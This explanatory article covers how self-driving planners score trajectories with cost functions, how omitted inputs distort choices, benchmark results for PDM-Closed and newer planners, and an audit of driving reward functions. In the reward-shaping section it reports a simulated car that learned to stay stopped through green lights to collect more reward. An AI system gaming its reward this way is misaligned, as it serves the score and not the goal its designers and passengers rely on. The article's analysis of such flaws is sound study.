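# Cost functions in self-driving cars: weighing the relevant inputs, and what happens when some are left out

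## How a planner scores possible moves

Several times a second, a self-driving car's planning software, or planner, decides where the car will go over the next few seconds. Many planners generate a set of possible trajectories, each consisting of a path and the speed at each point along it. They score each trajectory with a cost function and choose the one with the lowest score. The cost function usually adds up things the designers want the car to avoid, such as collision risk, delay, harsh braking and trouble for other road users, giving some more weight than others.

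The approach goes back at least to the driverless-car contests of the 2000s. *Practical Search Techniques in Path Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Dolgov, Thrun and colleagues) describes how Junior, Stanford's entry in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, smoothed its paths by minimising a weighted cost. A decade later, the Chinese company Baidu had dozens of cars running a planner that optimised path and speed. The cars had covered about 68,000 km by May 2018, according to *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (2018). Researchers were still publishing planners with weighted-sum costs in September 2026.

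A cost function is appealing partly because it puts the trade-offs in one place, where engineers can read and adjust them. But the planner chooses a move based only on the score, so it ignores any fact that doesn't affect the score. If that fact matters to the decision, it is an omitted input. This raises the questions of whether a cost function can capture everything that matters on a road, and what the car does when it doesn't.

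### From sensors to a plan

In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) describe the common self-driving system as having four components: perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns raw sensor data into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a class such as "pedestrian". Prediction forecasts what those objects will do. The planner picks a trajectory based on that forecast, and control operates the steering, throttle and brakes to follow it.

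In *Safe Temporal Planning for Urban Driving*, Cserna, Doyle and colleagues divide planning into choosing a route, choosing a behaviour ("stop at the stop sign") and motion planning, which produces the trajectory. They note that designers expect planners to run about ten times a second. The car therefore drives only the first stretch of most plans before a new one replaces it, and it can often recover from a bad choice if the next cycle has better information.

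The planner relies on the perception system to detect objects and the prediction system to forecast their movements, and it scores trajectories against both. In *Planning and Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and Rus (2018) observe that most traditional planning methods treat the future paths of other road users as known. They also describe "end-to-end" systems, which go from sensor data to driving commands without these separate stages. Such systems may not contain a cost function that people can read.

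### The sum and its limits

In the sampling-based version, which *RACP* (2024) sets out in general form, the planner generates a set of candidate trajectories. It discards those that the car could not physically drive or that would hit something. Then it scores the survivors:

J(trajectory) = w₁ × c₁(trajectory) + w₂ × c₂(trajectory) + … + wₙ × cₙ(trajectory)

Each c is a term, one ingredient of the cost, such as delay. Each w is a weight, the number that fixes how much the term counts against the others. The planner takes the trajectory with the smallest J. FrenetiX, an open-source planner that the testing tool in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) uses to drive its simulated vehicles, follows the same order: reject the unsafe and the infeasible, then minimise a cost that the user defines. (Software that learns by trial and error uses a reward function, which is a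 cost function with the sign reversed.)

The terms in the sum vary widely between planners. The planner in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) has five: progress along the route, position relative to the lane centre, the lane boundary, the squared difference between actual and reference speed, and driving backwards. Every set of weights implies exchange rates between terms, and those for the off-road vehicle in *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) are unusually easy to see because the weights have units attached. Each second of driving adds 5 units to the cost, and each metre left to the goal at the end of the plan adds 15. A plan that finishes a metre closer therefore scores better if it takes less than three extra seconds, other things being equal.

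The conditions that the planner applies before scoring are hard constraints, which rule out any trajectory that violates them, whatever its other merits. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* points out that a hard constraint treats all violations as equivalent, so when some violation is unavoidable, it does not help the planner find the smallest one. A soft constraint does, because it penalizes larger violations more. However, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the penalty, so the planner may choose a trajectory that violates the constraint.

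In *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Naidja, Font and colleagues (2025) convert comfort limits into penalties. Their first formula minimises a weighted sum of travel time and a safety term, subject to limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a lurch). Because problems with such constraints are slow to solve, they then move the jerk limits into the sum as penalties that are zero within the limits and grow exponentially beyond them. The safety term is based on the moment when the zones around the two vehicles come closest or overlap most, rather than on an average over the whole manoeuvre. In their intersection case study, the car stopped for about 3.65 seconds and let the other vehicle through, although no explicit rule told it to yield. This is decent evidence that a weighted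 sum can make a car yield sensibly, but it comes from only one encounter.

Shah and colleagues handle collisions with a constraint instead of including them in the cost. The cost counts only departures from a reference path and rough control, while the constraint requires the probability of avoiding a collision to stay above a chosen level at each step. Any risk within the permitted level therefore adds nothing to the cost. If one trajectory barely satisfies the constraint and another satisfies it by a wide margin, the planner picks whichever tracks the reference path better.

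Traffic law doesn't fit either treatment well. Schwarting and colleagues point out that a car that must never break a rule may have no legal way to get around an illegally parked vehicle. Designers can put the rules into the cost function, or they can rank them and let the car break the lowest-ranked first, as *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) does.

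### Two meanings of "heuristic"

Engineers sometimes call a driving cost function a heuristic, meaning a hand-made rule of thumb. They decide that a metre should be worth three seconds by trying values and watching how the vehicle behaves, not by deriving the number from first principles. "Heuristic" also has a narrower meaning in search algorithms, and mixing up the two meanings leads to confusion about what can go wrong.

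The narrower meaning comes from Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, which introduced the A* algorithm (pronounced "A star"). A* looks for the cheapest route through a network of points, or nodes, where each link has a known cost. For each node n that it might explore next, it computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the lowest-cost route found so far from the start to n, and h(n), the heuristic, estimates the remaining cost from n to the destination. The algorithm always explores the node with the lowest f. For a road map, h(n) might be the straight-line distance to the destination, since no road can be shorter than that.

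Hart and colleagues proved that A* finds a lowest-cost path if h(n) never exceeds the true remaining cost. An estimate that is too low only wastes effort. In the extreme case, where h(n) = 0 everywhere, the search has no information about where the goal lies and explores many nodes that a better estimate would have let it skip. An estimate that is too high is worse, because the search can miss the lowest-cost path. Suppose the route through A costs 4 so far with 6 to go, and the route through B costs 5 so far with 6 to go. The route through A has the lower total, 10 compared with 11. But if h puts A's remaining cost at 9, then f(A) is 13, and the algorithm explores B first, reaches the goal at a cost of 11 and stops without finding the better route through A.

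Junior used heuristics both to search for a path and to improve it afterwards. For the search, Dolgov and colleagues compared ways of estimating the remaining cost. On one problem, the algorithm expanded 21,515 nodes with straight-line distance and 1,465 with an estimate that accounted for the car's limited turning ability but ignored obstacles. In a setting with dead ends, the turning-based estimate led to 68,730 expansions, and adding a second estimate that accounted for obstacles reduced this to 10,588. Junior's software then improved the path by minimising a hand-made cost with four weighted terms: closeness to obstacles, collision, excessive curvature and lack of smoothness.

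Good search estimates, h(n), are hard to find for road driving. Cserna and colleagues describe this difficulty for the "complex cost function of urban driving" and mention an earlier planner that resorted to exhaustive search. A poor h(n) is a fairly benign fault, though. It slows the search or leads it to return a path that costs more than necessary, and an engineer can detect either problem by running a slower, complete search and comparing the totals.

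No such check exists for a poor cost function, because it gives the wrong path the lowest cost. A perfect search then finds the wrong path every time, however fast the computer. Hart and colleagues' theorem doesn't protect against this, because they left the question of how to assign realistic costs outside their theory. They wrote that the investigator must first "ensure that the model is an adequate representation of the problem". Omitting a relevant input is a fault in the cost function, not in the search.

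### A car behind a stopped van

Imagine a car stuck behind a stopped van on a two-way street, with another car approaching in the opposite lane. The numbers here are invented. The cost function is

cost = delay in seconds + 2 × discomfort + 1000 × collision probability

and the planner has three candidates. The car can wait for the oncoming car to go by. It can creep out for a better view, ready to tuck back in. Or it can pass now.

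| Move | Delay | Discomfort | Collision probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Creep out | 5 | 1 | 0.001 | 8 |
| Pass now, assuming the oncoming driver slows | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 3 |
| Pass now, counting the chance that he does not | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 22 |

If the planner accounts for the chance that the oncoming driver keeps his speed, passing costs 22 and creeping out costs 8, so the car creeps out. *Planning for Safe Abortable Overtaking Maneuvers in Autonomous Driving* (2021) aims for roughly this behaviour, in which the car intrudes on the other lane as little as clearance allows and keeps the ability to abort. If the planner assumes that the oncoming driver will slow, passing costs 3, so the car pulls out in front of him.

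Omitting one input has changed the choice from creeping to passing, while every term and weight stayed the same. An engineer reading the formula would see a large weight on collision risk and might reasonably conclude that the planner accounts for oncoming traffic adequately. The error is in the collision probability fed into the formula. Even a small error there can change the decision, because passing beats creeping whenever the probability is below 0.006. The planner therefore has to distinguish a risk of a few in a thousand from a risk of twenty in a thousand, using a forecast of what another driver will do.

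The weight of 1000 is far too low, because it treats a certain collision as equivalent to 1000 seconds of delay, which is under 17 minutes. The probabilities in the example are far too high for a single manoeuvre, so the two roughly offset each other. Engineers tune a real planner's weights until the car behaves well, and in doing so they could compensate for an error in the forecasts without noticing it.

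### Five ways an input goes missing

The oncoming driver's intentions dropped out of the van example because an assumption took their place. There are other routes to the same result, and five cover most of what can happen:

1. Never sensed. The van hides the oncoming car and no sensor picks it up.
2. Lost before scoring. The sensors pick up the oncoming car, but the software discards it, or discards some fact about it, before the planner compares trajectories.
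3. Replaced by a fixed assumption. The software uses a set answer ("he will slow") where it needed an estimate.
4. No term. The planner has the fact, but nothing in the sum depends on it. The cost function above charges nothing for making the oncoming driver brake hard.
5. Wrong weight. The term exists and counts for too much or too little.

A vehicle may never sense some inputs, such as ice. *Utilizing Priors in Sampling-based Cost Minimization* (2024) considers icy or muddy patches that the vehicle cannot detect but separate sensors linked to a nearby computer can. Without that outside help, the vehicle has to assume the worst case, in which the whole map is hazardous. The hazard term measures the average share of a trajectory that overlaps a hazard, so this assumption raises every candidate's score by the same amount. The ranking does not change, and the term does not help the planner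 avoid the ice.

Shah and colleagues came close to directly testing the effect of losing information before scoring. Perception software often can't identify an object with certainty, and many systems pass on only the most likely class. The researchers compared two prediction models with the same core design, one that uses the full set of class probabilities and one that ignores them. They fed each model's forecasts to the same planner in closed-loop simulation, where the planner's choices change what happens next. With 8-second forecasts, the planner scored 0.79 with the first model and 0.55 with the second, where higher is better. With 3-second forecasts, the gap was smaller, 0.72 against 0.64.

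The driving scenarios in the test contained no class probabilities, so the better model did not have the input that sets it apart. The researchers attribute its advantage to more realistic estimates of its own uncertainty. If they are right, the advantage came more from how the model was trained than from the information it had when making a decision.

A third predictor in the same experiment assumed that every vehicle would hold its current velocity. At 8 seconds it scored 0.72, well ahead of the learned model that ignored class probabilities. The researchers suggest that this is because traffic moves at near-constant speed in many of the test scenarios. *Delay-aware Robust Control for Safe Autonomous Driving and Racing* (2022) makes the same assumption about obstacles in its planner, but notes that a more sophisticated predictor could be used instead. A fixed assumption like this works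 well while traffic matches it, so ordinary testing may not expose its weakness.

A missing term is easier to spot when the cost function is written out. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* uses five terms, none of which measures ride comfort. Unless another part of the planner handles comfort, a jerky trajectory and a gentle one can receive the same score. A reader has to think of comfort to notice that it is missing, but comfort is an easy thing to think of.

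Weights cause trouble even when the list of terms is good. *Utilizing Priors in Sampling-based Cost Minimization* describes its own weights as "highly sensitive and hand-tuned". In the van example, with the accurate probability of 0.02, the car creeps out only when the collision weight is between about 263 and 5000. The car passes at lower weights and waits at higher ones. The shape of a term can cause the same trouble. Dolgov and colleagues explain that the usual penalty for being near obstacles grows so high in narrow gaps that the planner treats a passable gap as closed. They scaled the penalty to the room available, which kept narrow openings navigable.

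These five faults can look identical from outside the car. A car that pulls out in front of oncoming traffic may have failed to detect it, lost track of it, wrongly predicted what a driver would do, or given the risk too little weight. The public evidence often comes from a recall report, in which a manufacturer describes a safety defect and its remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. These reports rarely include details of how the software is built, so the claim that a cost function was at fault is usually an inference from the behaviour described.

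## A hand-written scoring function that won a planning contest

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) presents PDM-Closed, a planner made of hand-written rules. The planner's code is public, so anyone can check what its score takes into account. PDM-Closed formed the core of the entry that won the 2023 nuPlan contest. nuPlan is a dataset and simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore.

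The winning entry also included a learned model, which corrected the later part of each trajectory. The team added it because nuPlan measures both how well a planner drives in closed-loop simulation and how closely its eight-second plan matches what a human driver did, and PDM-Closed does badly on the second measure. In closed-loop simulation, the combination scored 92 or 93 out of 100, about the same as PDM-Closed alone, so the good driving came from the hand-written part.

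### From fifteen candidates to one

*Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) describes how PDM-Closed works. The planner first searches the map for a sequence of lanes that follows the route. It considers three paths: the centre line of those lanes and the lines one metre to either side of it. It pairs each path with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, which makes 15 candidates.

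The speed along each candidate comes from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula that is more than twenty years old:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and Δv the speed at which the gap is closing. The desired gap, s*, grows with speed and grows further if the car is catching up. PDM-Closed uses a minimum gap s₀ of 1 m, a time headway T of 1.5 s, a maximum acceleration a of 1.5 m/s², a braking parameter b of 3 m/s² and an exponent δ of 10. For a car travelling at 10 m/s, the desired gap is 16 m if the vehicle ahead is going equally fast and about 40 m if it is stationary. The formula makes the car brake whenever the real gap is shorter than the desired one.

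To score the candidates, the planner forecasts where other road users will be by assuming that each will keep its current speed and direction. It treats a red light on the route as a stationary obstacle.

To save computing time, the planner also considers only the nearest 50 vehicles, 25 pedestrians, 10 bicycles and 50 static objects. In a dense crowd, it therefore leaves out the 26th-nearest pedestrian before scoring. This is probably harmless in most traffic, because the nearest people usually matter most.

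PDM-Closed then simulates four seconds of each candidate with a simple model of the car and its steering controller. A car doesn't follow a planned path perfectly, so the planner uses this simulation to score the path the car would actually take. It selects the candidate with the highest score, but emergency braking can replace that candidate if it would lead to a collision within two seconds.

### Gates, terms and weights

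The score works like a cost function with the sign reversed, so higher is better:

score = (collision × drivable area × direction) × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

The three factors in the first bracket are gates. Each equals 1 when nothing is wrong, and a lower value shrinks the whole score. The second bracket is an ordinary weighted sum. The formula closely follows nuPlan's own, which uses these thresholds:

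| Ingredient | Role | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Gate | 0 for an at-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian; 0.5 for a static object such as a traffic cone; otherwise 1 |
| Drivable area | Gate | 0 if the car leaves it; otherwise 1 |
| Direction | Gate | 0 after more than 6 m in oncoming traffic; 0.5 after more than 2 m; otherwise 1 |
| Progress | Weight 5 | Between 0 and 1 |
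| Time to collision | Weight 5 | 1 if the car always stays more than 0.95 s from a collision at current velocities; otherwise 0 |
| Comfort | Weight 2 | 1 if acceleration, jerk and similar measures stay within limits; otherwise 0 |

PDM-Closed measures progress against the candidate that gets furthest without triggering a gate, while nuPlan measures it against the human driver in the recording. Dauner and colleagues also dropped two parts of nuPlan's score. They left out the speed-limit term, which has a weight of 4, because their candidates never aim to exceed the limit. They also left out a gate that sets the score to zero if the car makes less than 20% of the human driver's progress, because a planner on the road can't know how far a human would have gone.

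To see what a gate does, suppose a van pulls out of a side street and the planner has two candidates left. The car can brake hard in its lane, which brings it within 0.95 s of a collision and exceeds the comfort limits, or it can swing smoothly across the pavement, which is outside the drivable area. The example is invented, but it uses PDM-Closed's weights. Braking gets the full progress score because it is the only candidate that doesn't trigger a gate.

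| Candidate | Progress | Time to collision | Comfort | Weighted average | Score with the gate | Score with a penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard in lane | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5/12 = 0.42 | 0.42 × 1 = 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Swing across the pavement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12/12 = 1 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

With the gate, the car brakes. If the designers replace the gate with a penalty of 0.5 for leaving the drivable area, the car drives across the pavement. The penalty is three times what comfort can add to the score, but the pavement candidate gains more than 0.5 on the other terms.

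A penalty above 1 would have kept the car off the pavement, because the weighted average can't exceed 1. But a fixed penalty works only when the other terms have a ceiling. If a cost function counts delay in seconds, a long enough wait will outweigh any fixed penalty. Plain sums are still used in the Autoware Foundation's open-source driving software, which includes a trajectory ranker that adds weighted metrics for safety, comfort and efficiency into one number.

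Gates have the same weakness as hard constraints. If every candidate leaves the drivable area, they all score zero, so one that puts a wheel over the edge ranks no better than one that ends in a ditch.

Some facts make little or no difference to the score. Being hit from behind does not count as an at-fault collision, and the time-to-collision term ignores vehicles behind the car. A candidate that brakes sharply in front of a close follower therefore loses at most its comfort marks, which are a sixth of the total. A stationary car passes the gates, the time-to-collision check and the comfort check, so it scores at least 7/12, or 0.58, whereas nuPlan can give the same behaviour zero.

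### Results in ordinary traffic

Researchers usually compare nuPlan planners on Val14, a set of 1,118 short scenarios of 14 types. In the version of the test where other vehicles react to the car, PDM-Closed scored 92. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) lists the scores of four learned planners on the same set: 75 for GameFormer, 73 for DTPP, 55 for GC-PGP and 50 for Urban Driver. IDM on its own, following the centre line at a single target speed, scored 77, higher than all four.

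PDM-Closed had an advantage because it chooses trajectories using almost the same formula that nuPlan uses to score them. The simulated traffic may also have suited it. In the reactive test, IDM drives the other vehicles too, and Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Driving is a Game* that constant-velocity forecasts fit such traffic better than a learned predictor does. When they repeated the test with simulated drivers that behave more like people, PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 to 89, while GameFormer, one of the better learned planners in that test, scored 78. PDM-Closed's lead therefore doesn't depend on the artificial traffic, although it still benefits from the shared formula.

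### Results in rare situations

PDM-Closed can't change lanes, because none of its candidates leaves the current lane's centre line by more than a metre. It also can't account for how other drivers would respond to its moves, since its forecast for them is the same whatever the car does. (Some later planners do model those responses.)

Val14 did little to expose either gap. Hallgarten and colleagues searched it for scenarios where PDM-Closed scored below 60 and found 51. Twenty of the low scores came from simulation faults, such as an obstacle appearing from nowhere, eight from simulated drivers behaving unsafely, and 13 from basic failures such as getting stuck at a stop line. The other 10 involved collisions with pedestrians or at merges. None required the car to negotiate a lane change.

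They therefore built interPlan, a set of 80 scenarios made by adding obstacles, pedestrians, traffic or new destinations to nuPlan recordings. PDM-Closed had the best score of the eight existing planners they tested, but that score was only 42:

| Situation | PDM-Closed's score |
|---|---|
| Edging around a parked vehicle | 74 |
| Changing lanes in low, medium or high traffic | 62 in each |
| Pedestrians stepping into the road | 48 |
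| Construction zone | 18 |
| Overtaking a parked vehicle through the oncoming lane | 9 |
| Accident site | 0 |

At the accident sites, a human driver would see that the two crashed cars won't move and would drive around them carefully. PDM-Closed's score has no term for how long an obstacle is likely to stay, and the planner stopped behind the wreckage. Standing still loses few points under its own formula, but interPlan gives zero to a car that gets stuck behind an obstacle.

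With pedestrians, PDM-Closed did worse than plain IDM, which scored 66. Hallgarten and colleagues blame this on PDM-Closed evaluating speeds over a short horizon, which they give as two seconds. In two scenarios, a collision was unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that horizon. In another, the car swerved past the pedestrians at high speed when it could have stopped. PDM-Closed's score doesn't penalize passing close to a person at speed unless the car is on course to hit them.

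The lane-change score of 62 is misleading because PDM-Closed never reached the target lane. interPlan counts completed lane changes as only one term in the weighted average, so a planner can fail to change lanes and still earn most of the marks by driving safely and smoothly. A planner called IDM+MOBIL, which adds a rule for judging when a lane change is safe, reached the target lane 52% of the time. It averaged only 54, partly because it sometimes collided or left the road.

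interPlan is small, with ten hand-designed scenarios of most types, so one scenario can move a type's score by ten points. A fall from 92 to 42 is far too large to dismiss on those grounds, but small differences between planners mean little.

### Missing candidates

Some of these failures don't come from the score. A planner can't choose a lane change it never generated, however good its cost function is. This fault is different from an omitted input, though the car's behaviour may look the same.

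A planner called SPDM helps separate the effect of better candidates from the effect of modelling other drivers' reactions. It extends PDM-Closed with candidates that move into neighbouring lanes, but it keeps the constant-velocity forecast and scores collision, progress and comfort. On interPlan's 30 lane-change scenarios, Distelzweig and colleagues report 84 for SPDM and 62 for PDM-Closed. Their own planner, BIBeR, takes SPDM's candidates and adds a model of how other drivers respond. A version of BIBeR scored less than half a point above SPDM in ordinary simulated traffic, but with the more human-like drivers it scored 70 to SPDM's 63. Better candidates therefore explain most of the improvement in ordinary traffic, though the missing reactions also matter when the simulated drivers are more human-like.

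Hallgarten and colleagues tried another way to widen the choice, in which a language model picked a behaviour, such as merging left or overtaking, and PDM-Closed generated and scored trajectories around it. The overall interPlan score rose from 42 to 53 with one language model and to 48 with another, but fell to 40 with a third, which suggests that the extra options helped only when the language model was good enough at picking among them.

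### Against the planners of 2025 and 2026

PDM-Closed remained competitive on ordinary driving. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) compares it with several newer planners. Distelzweig and colleagues provide the figures for BIBeR-CV, the version of their planner that first filters out candidates using constant-velocity forecasts.

| Planner | Type | Val14, reactive traffic | interPlan |
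|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned in simulation | 93.8 | – |
| FlowDrive* | Learned, with added rules | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| BIBeR-CV | Rules plus a model of reactions | 92.8 | 60.1 |
| Mosaic | PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* combined | 94.2 | 54.1 |

Every newer planner in the table except FlowDrive scores at least as high as PDM-Closed on Val14, but the best is only about two points ahead. On interPlan, the gap reaches 19 points.

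Mosaic runs PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* side by side and chooses between their proposals at every step. Its score has the same form as PDM-Closed's, with weights of 5 for progress, 7 for time to collision and 2 for comfort. It also restores a progress gate, using the distance expected at the car's current speed instead of the human driver's record. Most of the pass-or-fail values become graded. For example, the collision gate depends on how much of the car's outline overlaps the other object, so a light graze scores close to 1.

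A proposal that includes a graze could therefore get an acceptable score, but Mosaic has a separate check that rejects any proposal with an at-fault collision in the next two seconds. If it rejects both, the car brakes at 8 m/s². PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* originally had weaker checks, which worked only below 5 m/s and braked the car at 4.05 m/s², nuPlan's limit for comfortable braking.

Mosaic had 16 at-fault collisions across the 1,118 Val14 scenarios, while each planner on its own, with its original check, had 25. PDM-Closed had 17 when Le Large and colleagues gave it the stricter check and the stronger brakes, so combining the planners added almost nothing to safety. When they removed the check from Mosaic, collisions rose to 40, because it then had to select one of two proposals even when both led to a crash. Le Large and colleagues attribute ten of the 16 remaining collisions to unavoidable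 faults in the benchmark and four to the constant-velocity forecast and perception noise. They conclude that the other vehicle was at fault in the last two.

### Changing the weights and removing the terms

Distelzweig and colleagues used Test14-hard, which contains up to 20 of the hardest scenarios for each of 14 types, to test how much hand-tuned weights matter. BIBeR's score has a penalty of 1.5 for colliding or getting too close, a progress term weighted 0.9 and a comfort term weighted 0.15. Unlike PDM-Closed's score, it adds the collision penalty to the other terms and has no collision gate.

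Changing these weights had only a minor effect on the result. Removing a whole term caused a noticeable drop, and removing progress caused the largest. The paper plots these changes but does not give their sizes in its text. In a similar test of Mosaic, Le Large and colleagues halved and doubled the weights for progress and time to collision, and the Val14 score stayed between 93.85 and 94.18.

Both results fit the stopped-van example. The car creeps out at any collision weight from about 263 to 5000, so halving or doubling the weight of 1000 doesn't change what it does, but removing the collision term makes it pass immediately. But neither test shows that weights never matter. Distelzweig and colleagues kept their weights in sensible ratios and never weighted comfort above progress. Averages can also hide a few scenarios in which a small change in weight would change the decision.

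How much a term mattered also depended on the scenario. Removing the collision terms hurt BIBeR more in interPlan's lane changes, where the car interacts more with other traffic, than on Test14-hard. Progress, comfort and collisions all count towards nuPlan's score, so a planner that ignores one of them is likely to lose marks. But if a test leaves something out, such as whether the driver behind has to brake hard, adding or removing a term for it may not change the score.

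### Omissions in the test score

Another benchmark, NAVSIM, shows how a test comes to leave things out. NAVSIM gives planners camera images from recorded drives and scores the four-second trajectory each planner produces. Its first version used a score derived from PDM-Closed's, with gates for collisions and the drivable area, and the same weights of 5, 5 and 2 for time to collision, progress and comfort.

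Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) explain in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* why they left out several other terms. They tried to penalise running red lights, but the traffic-light labels were unreliable and often showed the human driver committing violations that hadn't happened. In the first version, a planner could therefore run a red light without losing points, as long as it met the other conditions. The team also implemented terms for driving direction and speed limits, but excluded them because they had technical problems or little effect. A later update measured driving direction but didn't count it in the score.

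NAVSIM's *The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS)* lists the four terms that the second version added. The terms for traffic lights and driving direction are gates, while those for lane keeping and a further measure of comfort are part of the weighted average, each with a weight of 2. The lane-keeping term switches off at intersections, where the centre lines on the map often don't match the road markings.

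The second version also does not penalize a failure if the human driver in the recording failed on the same measure, as the Autoware Foundation explains in its description of the score. This removes many false penalties caused by bad labels, but it also lets the planner run a red light without losing points when the human really did run it. The score still leaves out the speed limit, which accounts for a quarter of the weighted average in nuPlan.

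NAVSIM also inherited a limitation from PDM-Closed. It measures a planner's progress against an estimate of the furthest the car could safely have gone, which it gets by searching PDM-Closed's candidates. The progress score is capped at 1, so when a blocked lane stops all of those candidates, a planner that finds a safe way around gets no more credit for progress than one that waits behind the obstruction.

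## What an audit of 19 driving reward functions found

Unlike PDM-Closed, which uses its score while driving, reinforcement learning uses one during training. The software drives in a simulator, collects a reward at each step and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that earns the highest total. A fault in the reward function affects how the car drives, and engineers can't find that fault by reading the trained network.

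In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked published reward functions for such faults. They gathered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. These included every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from specialist autonomous-driving venues. They arbitrarily chose 10 as "focus papers" and wrote to most of the authors for details that the papers left out.

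They then applied eight checks, which they say work equally well on cost functions:

| Check | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Rewarding a way of driving as well as outcomes | 13 of 19 papers, and arguably 2 more |
| Preference order | Scoring a clearly worse trip above a better one | 7 of 9 functions |
| Risk tolerance | Allowing more crashes than people would accept | 9 of 9 functions |
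| Loopholes | The trained car earns reward through behaviour nobody wanted | None catastrophic, one mild |
| Missing term | Leaving out an outcome that matters | No count |
| Redundant term | Counting the same outcome twice | No count |
| Trial and error | Adjusting the function until the trained car drives well | 8 of the 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Omitting details such as when a simulated drive ends | 9 of 10 focus papers |

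Knox and colleagues treat a failure on any of the top four checks as a fault in the reward function and a failure on any of the others as a warning.

### Rewarding a way of driving

Textbooks advise designers to reward outcomes, such as arriving safely, and let the software work out how to achieve them. But arrival comes only at the end of a drive, so software that has never reached its destination gets little feedback to learn from. Many designers therefore also reward behaviour that usually goes with good driving, a practice called reward shaping. The audited functions rewarded overtaking and keeping away from other vehicles, for example, and penalised drifting from the lane centre. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

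The software can also learn to collect the shaping reward instead of making progress along its route. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025, *CaRL*) observed this with the reward function of Roach, a popular planner trained in the CARLA driving simulator. Roach's function rewards the car for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light. CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so the car sometimes learned to stay stopped through the green and collect more reward at the next red. In many training runs the car eventually stopped doing this, but it still slowed down more than usual as it approached green lights.

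*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward of this kind can keep the software from pursuing its goal. In the paper's main example, the software can stay at a useful intermediate point or go on to a goal worth M, after which it has to wait a very long time before it can earn more. If the intermediate point earns just M/20 per step, the best strategy is to stay there forever. The example assumes a task that never ends, so it fits a car waiting at a light better than a whole trip.

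Some forms of shaping provably leave the best behaviour unchanged. One form rewards the car for getting closer to its destination and penalizes it equally for moving away, so driving in circles adds no net reward. Eight of the focus papers used shaping, but none separated it from the true reward or discussed such a guarantee.

Even outcomes are hard to measure well. Knox and colleagues consider a term for the share of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway gets the same average score on this term as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second.

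### A crash compared with staying parked

Suppose one car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and another stays parked. Most people would prefer the parked car. Knox and colleagues estimated how the reward functions in nine of the focus papers would score each car, leaving out one paper in which collisions appeared to be impossible. Seven of the nine functions scored the car that crashed higher.

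One of the seven came with the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA. It gives the car 1 point for each metre of progress, so on a 1 km route the crash scores about 501 and the parked car scores 0. On Knox and colleagues' reading, the collision itself subtracts at most 0.00002 points. Driving entirely in the opposite lane subtracts 2 points, 100,000 times as much.

A function can get this order right and still allow far too much risk. To measure that, Knox and colleagues find the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

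score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

For example, let a completed trip score 100, a crash −900 and staying parked 0. Then 0 = 100p − 900(1 − p), which gives p = 0.9, or nine completed trips for every crash. If each trip is 10 km and crashes happen halfway, the car drives 9 × 10 + 5 = 95 km per crash. According to this function, a car that crashes any less often than that should drive rather than stay parked. In general,

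km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

The break-even crash rate depends on the length of the trip. With the same scores and a 1 km trip, it is one crash per 9.5 km.

Knox and colleagues compared the results with a rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk 16–17-year-old drivers in the United States. They multiplied the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group by 37 to account for the alcohol. None of the nine functions required safer driving than that estimate. Seven scored driving above not driving even if every trip ended in a crash, and the other two broke even at one crash per 1.02 km and one per 0.11 km. The stricter of these break-even rates is 2,000 times the drunk teenagers' estimated rate of roughly one crash per 2,000 km. In the 10 km example, a crash would have to score about −20,000 instead of −900 for driving to break even at the teenagers' rate.

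These figures are approximate. Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and route lengths for several papers, and they ignored discounting, the common practice of giving later rewards less weight during training. One of the seven functions was for a racing video game. Police reports miss many minor collisions that a simulator would count. But only very large errors could account for a 2,000-fold gap.

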